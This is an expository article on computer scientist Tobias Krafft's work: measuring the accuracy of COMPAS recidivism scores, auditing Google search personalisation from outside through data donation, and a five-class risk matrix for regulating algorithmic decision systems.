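# Tobias Krafft on auditing and regulating algorithmic decision systems

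## Krafft's background and his study of reoffending predictions

Tobias D. Krafft is a German computer scientist who works on software that scores or classifies people. His publications deal with how outsiders can test such software when its operator keeps its workings secret, and how strictly the law should control it. He trained and did his research in Kaiserslautern, mostly in computer scientist Katharina Zweig's Algorithm Accountability Lab. The lab works in socioinformatics, the study of a system together with the people and institutions that use it or are assessed by it. Krafft wrote most of his publications with Zweig or other colleagues.

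His master's thesis on the prediction of reoffending, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikatoren im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2017), won first prize in that year's Weizenbaum award. FIfF, a German association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility, gives the award for student work, and Stefan Hügel gave the speech in Krafft's honour, *Laudatio für den 1. Preis* (2017). In October 2024 the university, by then the RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau, accepted his doctoral thesis, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2024), on testing such systems from outside. Before completing the doctorate, Krafft had co-founded a company, Trusted AI, which appears alongside the university on his workshop slides of May 2019, *Was kann „Künstliche Intelligenz“ (KI)* (2019). The lab now lists him as a former member, so the Kaiserslautern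 address on his papers is out of date.

### Scores, classes and recorded outcomes

The basic term in this work is the algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system. Krafft and Zweig (2019) define it as software that takes in information about a person and computes a single number from it. Their definition appears in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, an expert report for the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). They call the process classification when only a fixed set of results is possible, as when German motor insurers put each driver into one of 39 no-claims classes. Krafft and Zweig call it scoring when every person could in principle receive a different number, as with the credit rating from the German bureau Schufa.

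Many systems both rank and classify people. Zweig and Krafft (2018), in *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen*, describe software that orders people by score and then divides the list at a threshold. A classification can also serve as a forecast. The system finds the group of earlier people whom the new person most resembles and treats the share of that group who defaulted or reoffended as the new person's own risk, although that rate was observed in other people.

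Experts can write the decision rules by hand, but Krafft is mostly concerned with systems that derive them from data by machine learning. Developers of these systems need a ground truth, meaning recorded outcomes such as whether each person in an old data set reoffended. One algorithm learns the rules from these records, and a second, much simpler one applies them to new people. In *Funktionsweise und Fehlerquellen bei selbstlernenden Algorithmen*, a set of slides on the same reoffending example, Zweig (2017) explained that learning means adjusting the weights of the characteristics until a chosen quality measure is as high as possible. The choice of measure therefore affects what the system learns as well as how the finished system is graded.

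### The long chain of responsibilities

Choosing that measure is one of many decisions that Zweig, Fischer and Lischka (2018) set out in order as a "long chain of responsibilities" in a working paper, *Wo Maschinen irren können* ("Where machines can err"). Krafft did not co-write it, but he and Zweig published an extended version in the 2019 report. Slides for a graduation ceremony at TU Kaiserslautern (2018) show a version with seven links: development of the algorithm, implementation, data collection, data selection, choice of method, interpretation of the result, and action. Researchers, computer scientists, data scientists, and the companies and institutions that use the product are responsible for these steps.

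Researchers usually develop a learning method without a particular court or bank in mind, and their assumptions may not fit the one that later uses it. Programmers then implement the method and can introduce bugs.

Institutions and companies collect most of the data, and no later step can repair the gaps in their records. A police authority records the offences it learns about, but it learns little about people who stayed in prison. Krafft points out that an offender whom a judge considered dangerous and locked up could hardly ever prove the judge wrong. Similarly, a job applicant rejected by a system can hardly ever prove that the rejection was a mistake.

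Data scientists select which of the existing data the system will learn from. Krafft and Zweig give the example of Winterlight Labs, a Canadian company with a speech test for early signs of Alzheimer's and other diseases. It had trained its model on native English speakers with a particular dialect. Those with Alzheimer's had trouble finding words, so the model learned to associate short pauses with the disease. It later classified healthy people as having a disorder when they paused because they were less fluent in English.

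Data scientists also choose the learning method and decide what level of quality is acceptable. If they use an unsuitable quality measure, a weak system can look strong even when the data and code are sound. Krafft's thesis examines this step.

The official who reads the output then has to interpret it. The American system COMPAS, the thesis's test case, sorts offenders into ten risk levels, and the top three mean high risk relative to a norm group of 7,381 people. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" has misread it. In the last step, the official acts on the result. Krafft and Zweig expect human decision-makers to follow the machine more and more, and they do not think this is always bad. For example, a bank clerk who refuses even slightly risky customers for fear of blame may lend to them if the software supports it. In criminal justice, however, a person wrongly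 treated as dangerous may become a criminal as a result.

The chain helps an investigator decide whom to question and what to ask. It doesn't measure how often errors enter at each link, and because so many people make decisions, each can easily shift responsibility to the next.

### Two ways to grade a prediction

COMPAS arose because US states, with about 2.15 million prisoners and rising costs, wanted to know whom they could safely release. Civil-rights campaigners at first favoured careful data analysis for this purpose; Krafft later contrasted the American Civil Liberties Union's call for it in 2011 with its opposition in 2019. Northpointe, a company now called equivant, began developing COMPAS in 1998. To forecast reoffending, the system uses a formula that the company treats as a trade secret to turn the answers to 137 questions into a raw score, then places the person in one of ten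 levels. German courts used no such software when Krafft wrote, and he hoped they would learn from the American experience before anyone sold it to them.

Northpointe advertised COMPAS with studies that gave it an area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, of 0.68 to 0.71. To draw the curve, an evaluator moves the threshold for "high risk" from the strictest setting to the loosest and plots the share of reoffenders flagged against the share of non-reoffenders flagged at each step. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

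The positive predictive value, or PPV, answers a different question: of the people flagged, how many reoffend?

An invented example shows how much the AUC and the PPV can differ. If 100 of 1,000 people will reoffend, a system might flag 60 of them and 225 of the other 900. It has then caught 60% of the reoffenders and wrongly flagged 25% of the rest. The AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is (0.60 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.675 when the curve is drawn with straight lines through that one point. The PPV, the share of flags that are right, is only 21% (60 of 285). If 500 of the 1,000 people reoffend instead and the system flags both groups at the same rates, it flags 300 reoffenders and 125 others. The PPV rises to 71%, while the AUC is still 0.675, because the PPV depends heavily on the share of people who reoffend (the base rate) and the AUC does not depend on it.

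Krafft uses a version of the PPV that fixes the number of people flagged. If k people in the data reoffended, he takes the k people with the highest scores and calculates the share who reoffended, which he calls PPV<sub>k</sub>. Because the system flags as many people as reoffended, the number of wrong flags equals the number of missed reoffenders.

He then worked out how far the two measures can diverge. Let a be the PPV<sub>k</sub>, and let r be the number of reoffenders divided by the number of non-reoffenders, with r no greater than 1. Cut the ranked list after the first k people. Shuffling people within either part leaves a unchanged but moves the AUC. It is highest when the reoffenders stand first in each part, for then the only wrongly ordered pairs are non-reoffenders above the cut with reoffenders below it. It is lowest when they stand last in each part. This gives

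a(1 − r(1 − a)) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − r(1 − a)².

If there is one reoffender for every four people who don't reoffend, a system can reach an AUC of 0.75 even when none of its top k people reoffend. Krafft gives 0.75 as the largest gap between AUC and PPV<sub>k</sub>, but his formula allows a larger one when reoffending is rarer. For example, if a system ranks the only reoffender among ten people second, its AUC is 0.89 and its PPV<sub>k</sub> is 0.

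### What COMPAS scored

Such extremes show only what is possible. For a real case, Krafft used data that the American newsroom ProPublica had published on people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS has one scale for reoffending in general and another for violent reoffending. Krafft had the scores and outcomes but no access to the formula. In *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, Krafft and Zweig (2018) later used reoffending software as an example of what outsiders can analyse without that access.

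| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 11,777 | 12,526 |
| Reoffended within two years | 4,262 (36.2%) | 1,085 (8.7%) |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Reoffenders among the top k (PPV<sub>k</sub>) | 2,260 of 4,262 (53%) | 220 of 1,085 (20%) |
| Reoffenders among levels 8 to 10 | 57.8% | 17.8% |

The two scales have almost the same AUC, but measured by PPV<sub>k</sub>, one is right about half the time and the other a fifth of the time. Krafft gives the difference between the two measures on the violence scale as 0.48, based on rounded values. The exact values give 0.47.

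Krafft and Zweig use a number from this table in their 2019 report, where they cite the thesis and write that COMPAS is wrong about 80% of the offenders for whom it predicts a high risk of violent reoffending. The page they cite covers the 1,085 highest scores, which is Krafft's cut-off rather than the company's. Of those scores, 79.7% belonged to people with no recorded violent offence in the following two years. For the people whom COMPAS itself labels high risk, levels 8 to 10, the thesis implies 82.2%, so the report's statement holds and slightly understates the error rate. However, "high" on this scale never meant "more likely than not", and the people in those levels did commit violent offences at about twice the average rate.

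Krafft lists several weaknesses in his data. The data cover only one system and one county, he did not know exactly how the sheriff's office defined reoffending, and some of the people may have spent part of the two years in prison, where COMPAS was never meant to predict their behaviour.

### Which measure suits a judge?

The AUC became the standard for good reasons, although Krafft calls its frequent use apparently arbitrary. He reports the computer scientist Andrew Bradley's 1997 argument that the AUC depends neither on the threshold nor on the size of the groups. A developer who cannot know which threshold a court will choose needs the first property, and anyone who compares a tool in two places with different crime rates needs the second. Krafft relies on the second himself when he supports his Florida figure of 0.69 with a New York study that found 0.71. The AUC also suits tasks that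 only require ranking people, as when some US states use the scores to give scarce therapy places to those at highest risk.

Krafft objects that the AUC measures how well a system can pick out the one future reoffender from a pair of people, a choice judges almost never face. A judge has one person to assess and wants to know how reliable that person's label is. He adds that a system could earn a perfect AUC by giving every future reoffender a 10% risk and everyone else 9%, although these forecasts would help nobody. He concedes that PPV<sub>k</sub> would also be perfect. He also found that the standard for AUC is lower in criminal justice than in medicine. In a medical review he cites, an AUC between 0.70 and 0.80 is rated fair and only higher values are rated good, whereas researchers studying reoffending tools accept 0.65 to 0.75.

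The objection seems right for the use he has in mind, and the violence scale supports it. But PPV<sub>k</sub> is also an idealisation. It assumes that a judge knows how many people in the district will reoffend and can see all of them ranked, and Krafft admits that hardly any judge could state the base rate. A low hit rate also doesn't show that courts would do better without the software. He says experienced judges have a much better hit rate than random choice, but he has no data on them, and a case from his own introduction gives reason to doubt this. In 1966 a legal ruling forced New York to release Johnnie Baxstrom and 967 other offenders whom the authorities considered dangerous. Over four years, 14.2% of them reoffended, and only about 2.5% committed serious violent crimes.

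Another choice at the same link is which standard of fairness to use. ProPublica called COMPAS racist because it wrongly put African Americans into the high-risk class far more often than white people. The company replied, also correctly, that a given risk level meant the same reoffending rate for both groups. Zweig and Krafft explain, following the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues, why a system generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. In their thought experiment, 45 of 105 people in one group reoffend and 45 of 135 in the other. In each group, the high-risk class must contain five reoffenders for every non-reoffender, and about 22% of the remaining people must reoffend. Meeting these conditions requires putting six batches of six people from the first group into the high-risk class, and four batches from the second. This wrongly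 labels 6 of the 60 non-reoffenders in the first group (10%) and 4 of the 90 in the second (4.4%). Better software does not remove the conflict, so someone has to decide which standard to use.

In his recommendations, Krafft warns against using the AUC as the only measure, and he cites research on breast-cancer screening to argue against using the PPV alone. If courts keep the AUC, experts and judges must learn what they can and cannot conclude from a high value. Vendors should disclose enough for independent checks, and the state should step in if they refuse. The state should also fund research, since one donor-funded newsroom started the COMPAS debate.

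Later research supports the call for training more than it supports confidence in unaided judges. In *Genauigkeit von Algorithmen bei Vorhersage für Risiko von Rückfallkriminalität*, published by the German Science Media Center, an expert discusses experiments in which people and algorithms predicted reoffending. Accuracy depended strongly on the setting and on the quality of the information. People went by the details of the individual case and took little or no account of differing base rates, and the expert thought statistical forecasts can do better here. An official who ignores base rates will also misread a "high risk" label on the violence scale, where most such labels are wrong, mainly because the base rate is low.

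## Auditing a system from outside: Google search and later studies

Krafft could evaluate COMPAS without seeing its formula because ProPublica had published the scores together with what each person later did. Search results can't be checked this way, because nobody can say which ten links a voter ought to see after typing "Angela Merkel". In their 2018 chapter on how society can test algorithms, Krafft and Zweig describe black-box analysis, which covers both situations. The investigator feeds data into a system, records what comes out, and draws conclusions about the system's rules and quality from the relationship between the two. Investigators can measure errors if they know the true outcomes. Otherwise, they can still measure something narrower, such as how much the output differs from one user to the next.

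Krafft and Zweig did not simply demand the code, because disclosing how a ranking works can make it easier to manipulate. After Google's founders published their PageRank algorithm in 1998, website owners soon learned to exploit it with link farms, invisible keywords and links bought from trustworthy sites, which made the ranking worse. Designers therefore have to balance informing the public against preventing manipulation, and in many cases outsiders can learn what they need without the code.

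### Scraping, fake accounts and data donation

An investigator's options depend on what access the operator allows. In scraping, a program sends prepared queries through an official programming interface (API) or an automated browser and stores the replies. The investigator controls every query, but the replies may show only what the system gives a user with no history. With fake accounts, also called sock puppets, a program poses as a user and builds up a history by searching and clicking for a while. The investigator then compares what different invented users receive. The operator may detect and block these accounts, and an invented history may not resemble a real one.

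In a data donation, volunteers let software collect what a platform shows them. Their histories are genuine, but the researcher can't alter them and usually doesn't know what they contain.

In the slides *Black-Box-Analyse-Methoden*, Zweig says testers need unlimited access, knowledge of the exact form of the inputs and outputs, and anonymity, so that the operator can't recognise the test queries. She thinks some studies of personalisation need donations from real users because of their data histories. Fake users can often replace them, but only if the testers have an unlimited number of accounts that the operator can't identify as fake.

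### The 2017 election study

Krafft, Zweig and their colleague Michael Gamer used data donation in the weeks before the German federal election of 24 September 2017. Zweig led the project's development and ran it with AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation she had co-founded. Krafft helped develop it and did part of the analysis. Six state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting in Germany, paid for the project, and the news site Spiegel Online helped recruit volunteers.

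The question came from Eli Pariser, an American internet activist. In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* he described two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and received very different results. He feared that personalised services would give people only content that fits their existing views. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018), in *What did you see?*, take four conditions from his theory. The more strongly they hold, the greater the danger to society:

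1. A system selects content for each individual.
2. The selections overlap little, so one group never learns what another group reads.
3. The content is political and the perspectives differ drastically.
4. People in the bubble rarely use other sources, or use only sources that put them in a similar bubble.

The researchers designed the study to measure the first condition, but their overlap figures are also relevant to the second. They examined content by hand, and only in selected cases, and they collected no data on what else the volunteers read or watched. They considered social networks such as Facebook more vulnerable to filter bubbles but chose Google because a program can easily read its results page.

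Volunteers installed a plug-in for the Chrome or Firefox browser. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for 16 terms, the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians. It sent the first page of results to the researchers' server, along with the user's approximate location, browser language and login status. It did not click on any results. The team published the code, and volunteers could see which searches the plug-in ran in their name.

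The often-quoted figure of more than 4,000 donors refers to 4,384 installations, but the analysis used data from fewer people. The first Firefox version gave all its users the same identification number, so the team discarded their data, which made up 34% of the links from Google search. The team also dropped faulty lists and all weekends except the last, and kept only the searches at noon, 4 pm and 8 pm on 27 days. The later journal article, *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2019), uses 315,197 result lists from 1,759 people, of whom about 507 contributed on an average day.

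### How far the result lists overlapped

For each term and search time, the researchers counted the links shared by each pair of lists. They then subtracted the average number of shared links from the average list length and called the remainder the space for personalisation. Lists had about nine links because the team left out the "top stories", the news items that Google often places above the ordinary results. In searches for Angela Merkel, lists from German-language users had 9.02 links on average and two lists shared an average of 8.16, which leaves 0.86.

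This remainder is an upper limit on the average amount of personalisation in the choice of links, because two lists can also differ when the users live in different towns, use different languages or search some minutes apart. To see how much of the difference came from language and location, the team repeated the calculation on smaller sets of lists. It first kept only lists whose top stories carried a German time label such as "vor 4 Stunden" (4 hours ago), then only those from Berlin. Finally, it removed from the Berlin lists all links it had tagged by hand as regional.

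| Average number of links not shared | All lists | German-language | Berlin | Berlin without regional links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine politicians (lowest to highest) | 1.1–2.0 | 0.5–1.4 | 0.4–1.1 | 0.4–1.1 |
| AfD | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| SPD | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Greens | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| FDP | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Die Linke | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| CDU | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
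| CSU | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Searches for politicians produced nearly the same links for everyone. Searches for parties varied more, mainly because most parties have local branches with their own websites, so a user in Berlin saw the Berlin SPD's page while a user in Munich saw the Munich branch's. In the 2018 report, Krafft and colleagues counted 4,754 web domains in the Google results, and parties or politicians controlled 83% of them. The SPD had 1,043 and the CDU 944, but the AfD had only six.

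Removing regional links also shortens the lists, so the last column needs some care. For the Greens, the average Berlin list shrank from 9.0 links to 5.6, but the proportion of links not shared still fell from 19% to 11%, so region does explain much of the variety. It doesn't for the CSU, which stands for election only in Bavaria and for which the proportion stayed at 29 to 30%. The 2018 report found the same pattern for the whole country and attributed it partly to a shortage of Bavarian donors, many of whom were on summer holiday. It also found that searches for the CSU returned many news items that overlapped less, and recommended a closer look at their content.

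Counting shared links ignores their order, although people pay most attention to the top of the page. Krafft and colleagues therefore also compared the lists position by position. In German-language searches for politicians, the first link differed between two users in 7% of comparisons, the fifth in 50% and the tenth in 65%. For parties, the tenth link differed in 87%. These figures can exaggerate the reordering, because a single extra link near the top pushes every later link down one place. Kendall's tau, a measure of relative order in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was close to 0.9 for most terms.

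Some lists had almost nothing in common with the rest. A user in France who searched for "AfD" received pages about the Agence française de développement as well as the German party, and "CSU" led to Colorado State University. Some users with German internet addresses received similarly mixed results. The researchers could produce such lists by changing the search language in a Google account. They considered this the simplest explanation, though they could not prove it was the only one. The foreign news in the cases they inspected came from mainstream papers such as *The Guardian* and *Le Figaro*, and they found no drastically different political perspectives. Even so, people in Germany who searched in another language saw a noticeably different selection of media. The researchers asked what information first- and second-generation migrants should receive, and from which sources, for public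 debates to overlap.

### What the study can say about filter bubbles

Krafft and colleagues conclude that the space for personalisation was too small for filter bubbles to arise in these results. The data support this for the 16 names and five weeks they cover. In the journal article, the researchers also credit Google with having removed one of the pillars of Pariser's theory. The study can't show such a change, because they had no earlier measurement to compare with theirs.

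The volunteers selected themselves, and many were probably readers of Spiegel Online. The researchers acknowledge that the volunteers don't represent Google's users in Germany, but expect a representative sample to give similar results, noting that even English-language users in different countries received very similar lists. The choice of search terms seems a more serious limit. A search for a politician's name naturally returns the politician's website, Wikipedia entry and social media accounts, which leaves little room for other results, whereas a search for "refugees" or "taxes" might leave more.

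The study also affected the system it was measuring. Google Trends, the company's public record of search volumes, shows a clear rise in searches for the politicians Dietmar Bartsch and Katrin Göring-Eckardt after the plug-in's release. The researchers suspect that this had little effect on the results but could not check.

Low personalisation doesn't make results balanced, since an operator could show everyone the same slanted selection. The authors set this possibility aside, but the 2018 report touches on it by comparing how often news sites appeared in the top stories with the size of their audience. *Epoch Times* was the most overrepresented. The authors leave this question for further research, because a site's audience depends partly on Google.

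Evidence from other sources is mixed. In 2018 DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, claimed that Google's personalisation was keeping people in filter bubbles. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, tried three political search terms in normal and private browsing and found only minor differences. Google's spokesman Danny Sullivan replied that the company personalised very little and that results differed because of location and language. This fits the German data, although both DuckDuckGo and Google had a commercial interest in their answers. Researchers later ran automated profiles that browsed like humans for several months, when election news was abundant, and found stronger signs of personalisation. Google has also changed since 2017 and now often places an AI-written summary above the links, which a count of shared links would miss.

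### Advertisements for unproven treatments

The election plug-in did not transmit the advertisements on the results page. Krafft and other researchers studied such advertisements in *Data Donations for Mapping Risk in Google Search of Health Queries* (2020), a case study of unproven stem cell treatments. They checked which advertisements appeared after searches for terms such as "Parkinson" to find out whether sellers of these treatments were targeting patients.

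Data donation suits this question. Whether an advertiser reaches patients may depend on what Google has inferred about the person searching, and a researcher would struggle to invent a convincing history of illness. The election study looked at overlap between users because the worry was a divided public. A study of medical advertising needs a different measure, because one offer of an unproven therapy can harm the patient who sees it, whether or not anyone else does.

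*Why Do We Need to Be Bots?* (2020) discusses what prevents society from detecting bias in recommendation systems, and *Crucial Challenges in Large-Scale Black Box Analyses* (2021) the difficulties of large-scale studies. If a platform has no suitable API, researchers may have to imitate users with bots, and Krafft and his co-authors warn against underestimating how hard it is to build bots that the platform doesn't recognise.

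### A process for people who are not computer scientists

In 2020 Krafft and colleagues divided a black-box analysis into five steps:

1. Choose a form of access, such as scraping, fake accounts or donations.
2. Collect the data.
3. Clean the data.
4. Analyse the data with a suitable test.
5. Prepare the results and communicate them.

The first choice limits all the others. For instance, researchers who rely on donors cannot change one detail of a donor's history to see its effect.

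His doctoral thesis, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, offers a process model for people who know a field but lack the technical training to test its software. Krafft names patient and consumer advocates, charities, regulators, and centres of social and biomedical research as possible users. He developed and tested the model in several studies from different disciplines, and users can adapt it to the access they have to a system. He also wants it to show regulators how many resources outside analysis requires when platforms provide no direct access.

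Krafft thinks the model can help answer questions such as whether Google's search results aim at political manipulation. The election study suggests asking the more modest question of whether results differ between users. Researchers could measure that, but they cannot tell what a company intended by comparing lists of results.

A 2024 article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, also in *Tobias D. Krafft*, covers tests for bias. If testers know the correct outcomes, they can compare error rates between groups, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Without correct outcomes, they can still check whether a system selects the same share of each group, although equal shares are not always the right standard. They can also submit the same job application twice and change only the applicant's gender, but other characteristics often vary with gender, so the altered applicant may not resemble any real person.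 In metamorphic testing, testers state a rule in advance, for example that an applicant with more experience must never score lower than an otherwise identical one, and then look for violations. They can also compare the system with another that does the same job and examine the cases where the two disagree.

Paired applications require control over the inputs, so they suit scraping and fake accounts better than donations. These tests can all prove that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias, because nobody can try every possible input.

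### Can outsiders find causes?

A critic can object that outside tests show what a system does but not why, and the election study partly supports this objection. The researchers traced the strange foreign-language lists to a plausible cause by changing one setting, but they could not explain the changes in top stories. One user received three top stories for Katrin Göring-Eckardt at midnight and none four hours later.

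*Inside the black box*, a publication of the German Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), adds that complex models and Google's ranking systems are too large and change too often for anyone to fully inspect or replicate. Reading the source code is seldom an option because, as FES notes, few companies grant access to it. But the publication describes a case in which an outside test was enough to reveal a bias. In 2021, researchers found that Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm consistently favoured white faces in previews, and Twitter retired it.

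Krafft accepts in his thesis that black-box analysis alone cannot overcome some limitations. He asks for stronger rights for the people whose data a system uses, suitable interfaces for investigators, legal certainty for their work and continuous monitoring by watchdogs. The 2018 report had already explained that an interface for Facebook should give researchers the political content of a volunteer's feed without access to private messages. Without such an interface, volunteers must either open their whole account or send screenshots, which a program can't easily analyse. Continuous monitoring matters because any single result goes out of date. Krafft and Zweig thought society could keep monitoring Google at low cost, with changing search terms and a representative sample.

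These demands would improve outside tests, but more inputs and outputs still don't provide an explanation. The best answer to the critic is the 2018 report's proposal to inspect systems in stages. Outsiders first measure how strongly a service personalises. If the degree is low, the company faces less pressure to reveal its code. If it is high and users are isolated from one another, the system is investigated more deeply. Krafft and Zweig are stricter about software that public authorities use. They want a standard process for developing and continually evaluating it, so that citizens don't have to discover for themselves that a court relies on a poor system.

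The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) meets part of these demands. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and since October 2025 a supplementary regulation has set out the procedure. This comes close to the interface Krafft wants, but a company can ask the authority to amend a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. Applicants must also belong to a research organisation, so many of the advocates and charities for whom he wrote his model cannot apply for internal data on their own. Non-profit groups can qualify for access to publicly accessible data, in real time where technically possible, which helps with monitoring. However, it isn't clear that the results Google shows an individual user count as public, so data donations remain useful.

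The article also leaves researchers in some legal uncertainty, because it gives them no express right to run fake accounts. The Act covers online services, so these access rules do not apply to an employer's software for ranking applicants or a court's risk scores.

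## The risk matrix for regulating decision systems

The Digital Services Act grants access according to the type and size of an online service. In their January 2019 report for the vzbv, Krafft and Zweig instead proposed basing requirements on how much harm a wrong decision can do and how hard it is to have that decision reassessed. As these increase, the operator must disclose more and an overseer must be able to check more. This approach would also cover software used by employers and courts. They opposed applying the same controls everywhere because supervising an online shop's product suggestions as closely as medical software would tie up government and company staff for almost no benefit, and could slow innovation.

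Krafft and Zweig also saw a gap in existing law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, with wide exceptions, and entitles people to information about how their data is used. Citing an analysis by the legal scholars Wolfgang Schulz and Stephan Dreyer, they argued that the GDPR offers little protection against discrimination between groups. A person who sees only her own result can hardly detect such discrimination.

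### Transparency and verifiability

Krafft and Zweig separate two demands that public debate often mixes up. Transparency obliges an operator to disclose the learning method, its quality, the data and the system's role in the decision. This allows a rough assessment, but the reader still has to trust the operator. Verifiability (*Nachvollziehbarkeit*) lets an overseer test the information. For example, transparency about training data means naming its sources, while verifiability requires giving the overseer the data itself. Black-box analysis also provides some verifiability because it lets outsiders test an operator's claims.

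Disclosure can be almost useless on its own. In 2017 France published its software for calculating taxes, which had more than 17,000 variables and about 1,000 functions. The code was written in "m", a specially developed language, and came without a compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program. Researchers could not run it until a hackathon produced a compiler.

### The two axes

The horizontal axis of the risk matrix shows potential harm. Krafft and Zweig add up the harm that wrong decisions do to individuals, then add any further harm to society. An invented news story in a social media feed wastes a few seconds of each reader's time, but millions of such stories can destroy trust in a government. A copyright filter that wrongly blocks a comment does little harm to its author, but many such errors could damage the internet as a place for open debate. Krafft and Zweig call this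 additional harm "superlinear", but they give no formula for it or for the total harm to individuals.

An analyst cannot always find the harm by examining the software. In a survey of air passengers, 35% of Ryanair customers who did not pay extra for seats sat apart from their group, compared with an average of 18% across airlines. The safety risk became apparent only when the Royal Aeronautical Society studied emergency evacuations. Separated family members may run towards each other, against the escape routes, and slow everyone down. Krafft and Zweig therefore require a socioinformatic analysis that also covers how people's behaviour may change. The same system can also have different effects depending on its audience. An adult can reject a disturbing video that YouTube plays automatically, but a toddler whose parents have left the player running cannot. The matrix therefore classifies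 uses of a system rather than the system itself.

The vertical axis shows how easily a person can have a wrong decision reassessed. A shopper who gets poor suggestions can try another shop with different software. In the German states that check income tax returns automatically, taxpayers have no other tax office to go to, but they can object and have a human official reassess the case.

Product recommendations belong in the top left corner of the chart, where harm is low and reassessment is easy. Krafft and Zweig put China's citizen score in the opposite corner. They expected China to introduce the score in 2020, and it would reward or punish people for their behaviour and leave them no alternative.

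### The five regulatory classes

The matrix has five classes, a number that held up in discussions with experts. Each class includes the duties of those below it. The main examples come from recommender systems, which sort items by what they predict a user will want. These examples are meant to show that how a system is used matters more than its technology.

**Class 0** carries no standing duties. Personalised clothing advertisements belong here, since a bad suggestion does no real harm. If someone suspects that the system shows one group more expensive goods than another, an overseer can compare the average prices and test whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. If it is, the system may move up a class. The German Informatics Society had suggested that operators register all ADM systems, which Krafft and Zweig considered unnecessary at this level.

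**Class 1** is the minimum for any system used in a decision process that has to meet legal requirements. The operator must disclose the quality measure, the result and the learning method, explain whether the system advises a human or in effect decides, and provide an interface for black-box tests. Krafft and Zweig put Google's search engine here, but only with regard to filter bubbles and only while personalisation remains as low as in their 2017 study. Google partly met the standard. It had published more than 150 pages on how its human evaluators rate search results, but it kept their ratings secret, disclosed almost nothing about the learning method and offered no interface for research.

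**Class 2** also requires a description of the training and input data. An overseer can then look for characteristics the system may not legally use, and for proxies such as drugstore purchases, which can reveal a customer's sex. The operator must also supply enough results for the overseer to recalculate the claimed quality. Krafft and Zweig's example is personalised job advertising on platforms such as Stepstone, which might show certain jobs only to young people. They found no publication in which Stepstone disclosed its data, its quality measure or its score. They write that verifiability first becomes a duty in this class, although by their own definition the test interface in class 1 already provides some verifiability.

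**Class 3** requires full verifiability. The overseer receives the actual training data, plus either enough detail about the settings to repeat the training or a certified copy of the code, including the training code. Operators may use only learning methods whose decisions people can follow, such as linear or logistic regression and single decision trees on data with few characteristics. Krafft and Zweig give the example of software that chooses which voters see which election advertisements. German broadcasting law guarantees airtime to every party with at least one approved state list, and Krafft and Zweig want similar equality online. Because they did not consider neural networks explainable, their rule would exclude today's language models from class 3 uses unless someone found a reliable way to explain the models' decisions.

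**Class 4** covers applications so risky that operators should not use learning systems at all. In their overview, Krafft and Zweig allow an exception if someone proves a large enough overall benefit, but they do not repeat it in their discussion of the class or say who would judge the proof. They think society may need new democratic procedures to decide which applications belong in this class. They also suggest considering a complete ban on learning systems in personalised advertising for medical services, a subject Krafft took up in the 2020 study of stem cell advertisements.

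The duties in classes 1 and 2 address the problem in Krafft's thesis. A vendor that reports only an AUC meets the class 1 duty to name a quality measure, but in class 2 an overseer with the individual results could also calculate the PPV.

### Missing information and the case for one law

When too little is known about a system, Krafft and Zweig assume the worst possible harm, which can put the system in a higher risk class. They left Google in class 1 because outsiders could measure its personalisation. They put Facebook's news feed in class 2 because technical obstacles and data protection made a similar study nearly impossible. An operator can therefore improve its system's classification by disclosing more than the law requires.

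The incentive is sensible, but the rule is hard to apply in class 0, the lowest, where operators have no duty to disclose anything. The Ryanair case shows that a system that seems harmless can belong in a higher class. Overseers would impose the burdens the scheme is meant to avoid if they assumed the worst about every such system, but otherwise they depend on someone noticing the harm by chance.

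Krafft and Zweig reject an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspection body for algorithms modelled on the German organisations that test cars and machines. An inspector cannot approve an ADM system without knowing its social setting, since the same recommender may fall into class 0 in one setting and class 3 in another. They do support an agency that would enforce the disclosure duties and carry out some of the checks, alongside consumer organisations and other specialised groups.

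They also want one coherent general law that sets out the approach, with details for each field. If legislators instead wrote separate rules into consumer, employment, university and tax law, the rules would be harder to understand and enforce.

### The person judged as a principal

In 2020, Krafft and Zweig gave the matrix a theoretical basis in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, an article in *Regulation & Governance* written with Pascal König, who worked in social sciences at Kaiserslautern. The article uses agency theory, which economists and political scientists developed for cases in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent. The agent may have different interests from the principal and usually knows more. Agency loss is the difference between what the agent does and what the principal can legitimately expect.

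Krafft and colleagues call the people whom a system judges "external principals", although the principal would normally be the company or authority that buys the software. A job applicant, for example, has not hired the employer's software and has no right to a favourable result, but she can legitimately expect it not to discriminate against her. The agent, strictly speaking, is the system together with those who commission, design and operate it.

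The applicant doesn't know the system's qualities and objectives, what information it has about her, or what it does in the background. Krafft and colleagues don't expect her to overcome these disadvantages alone, because she would need time and expertise, and some faults only become visible across many cases. Regulators have to act for her, probably with help from other organisations.
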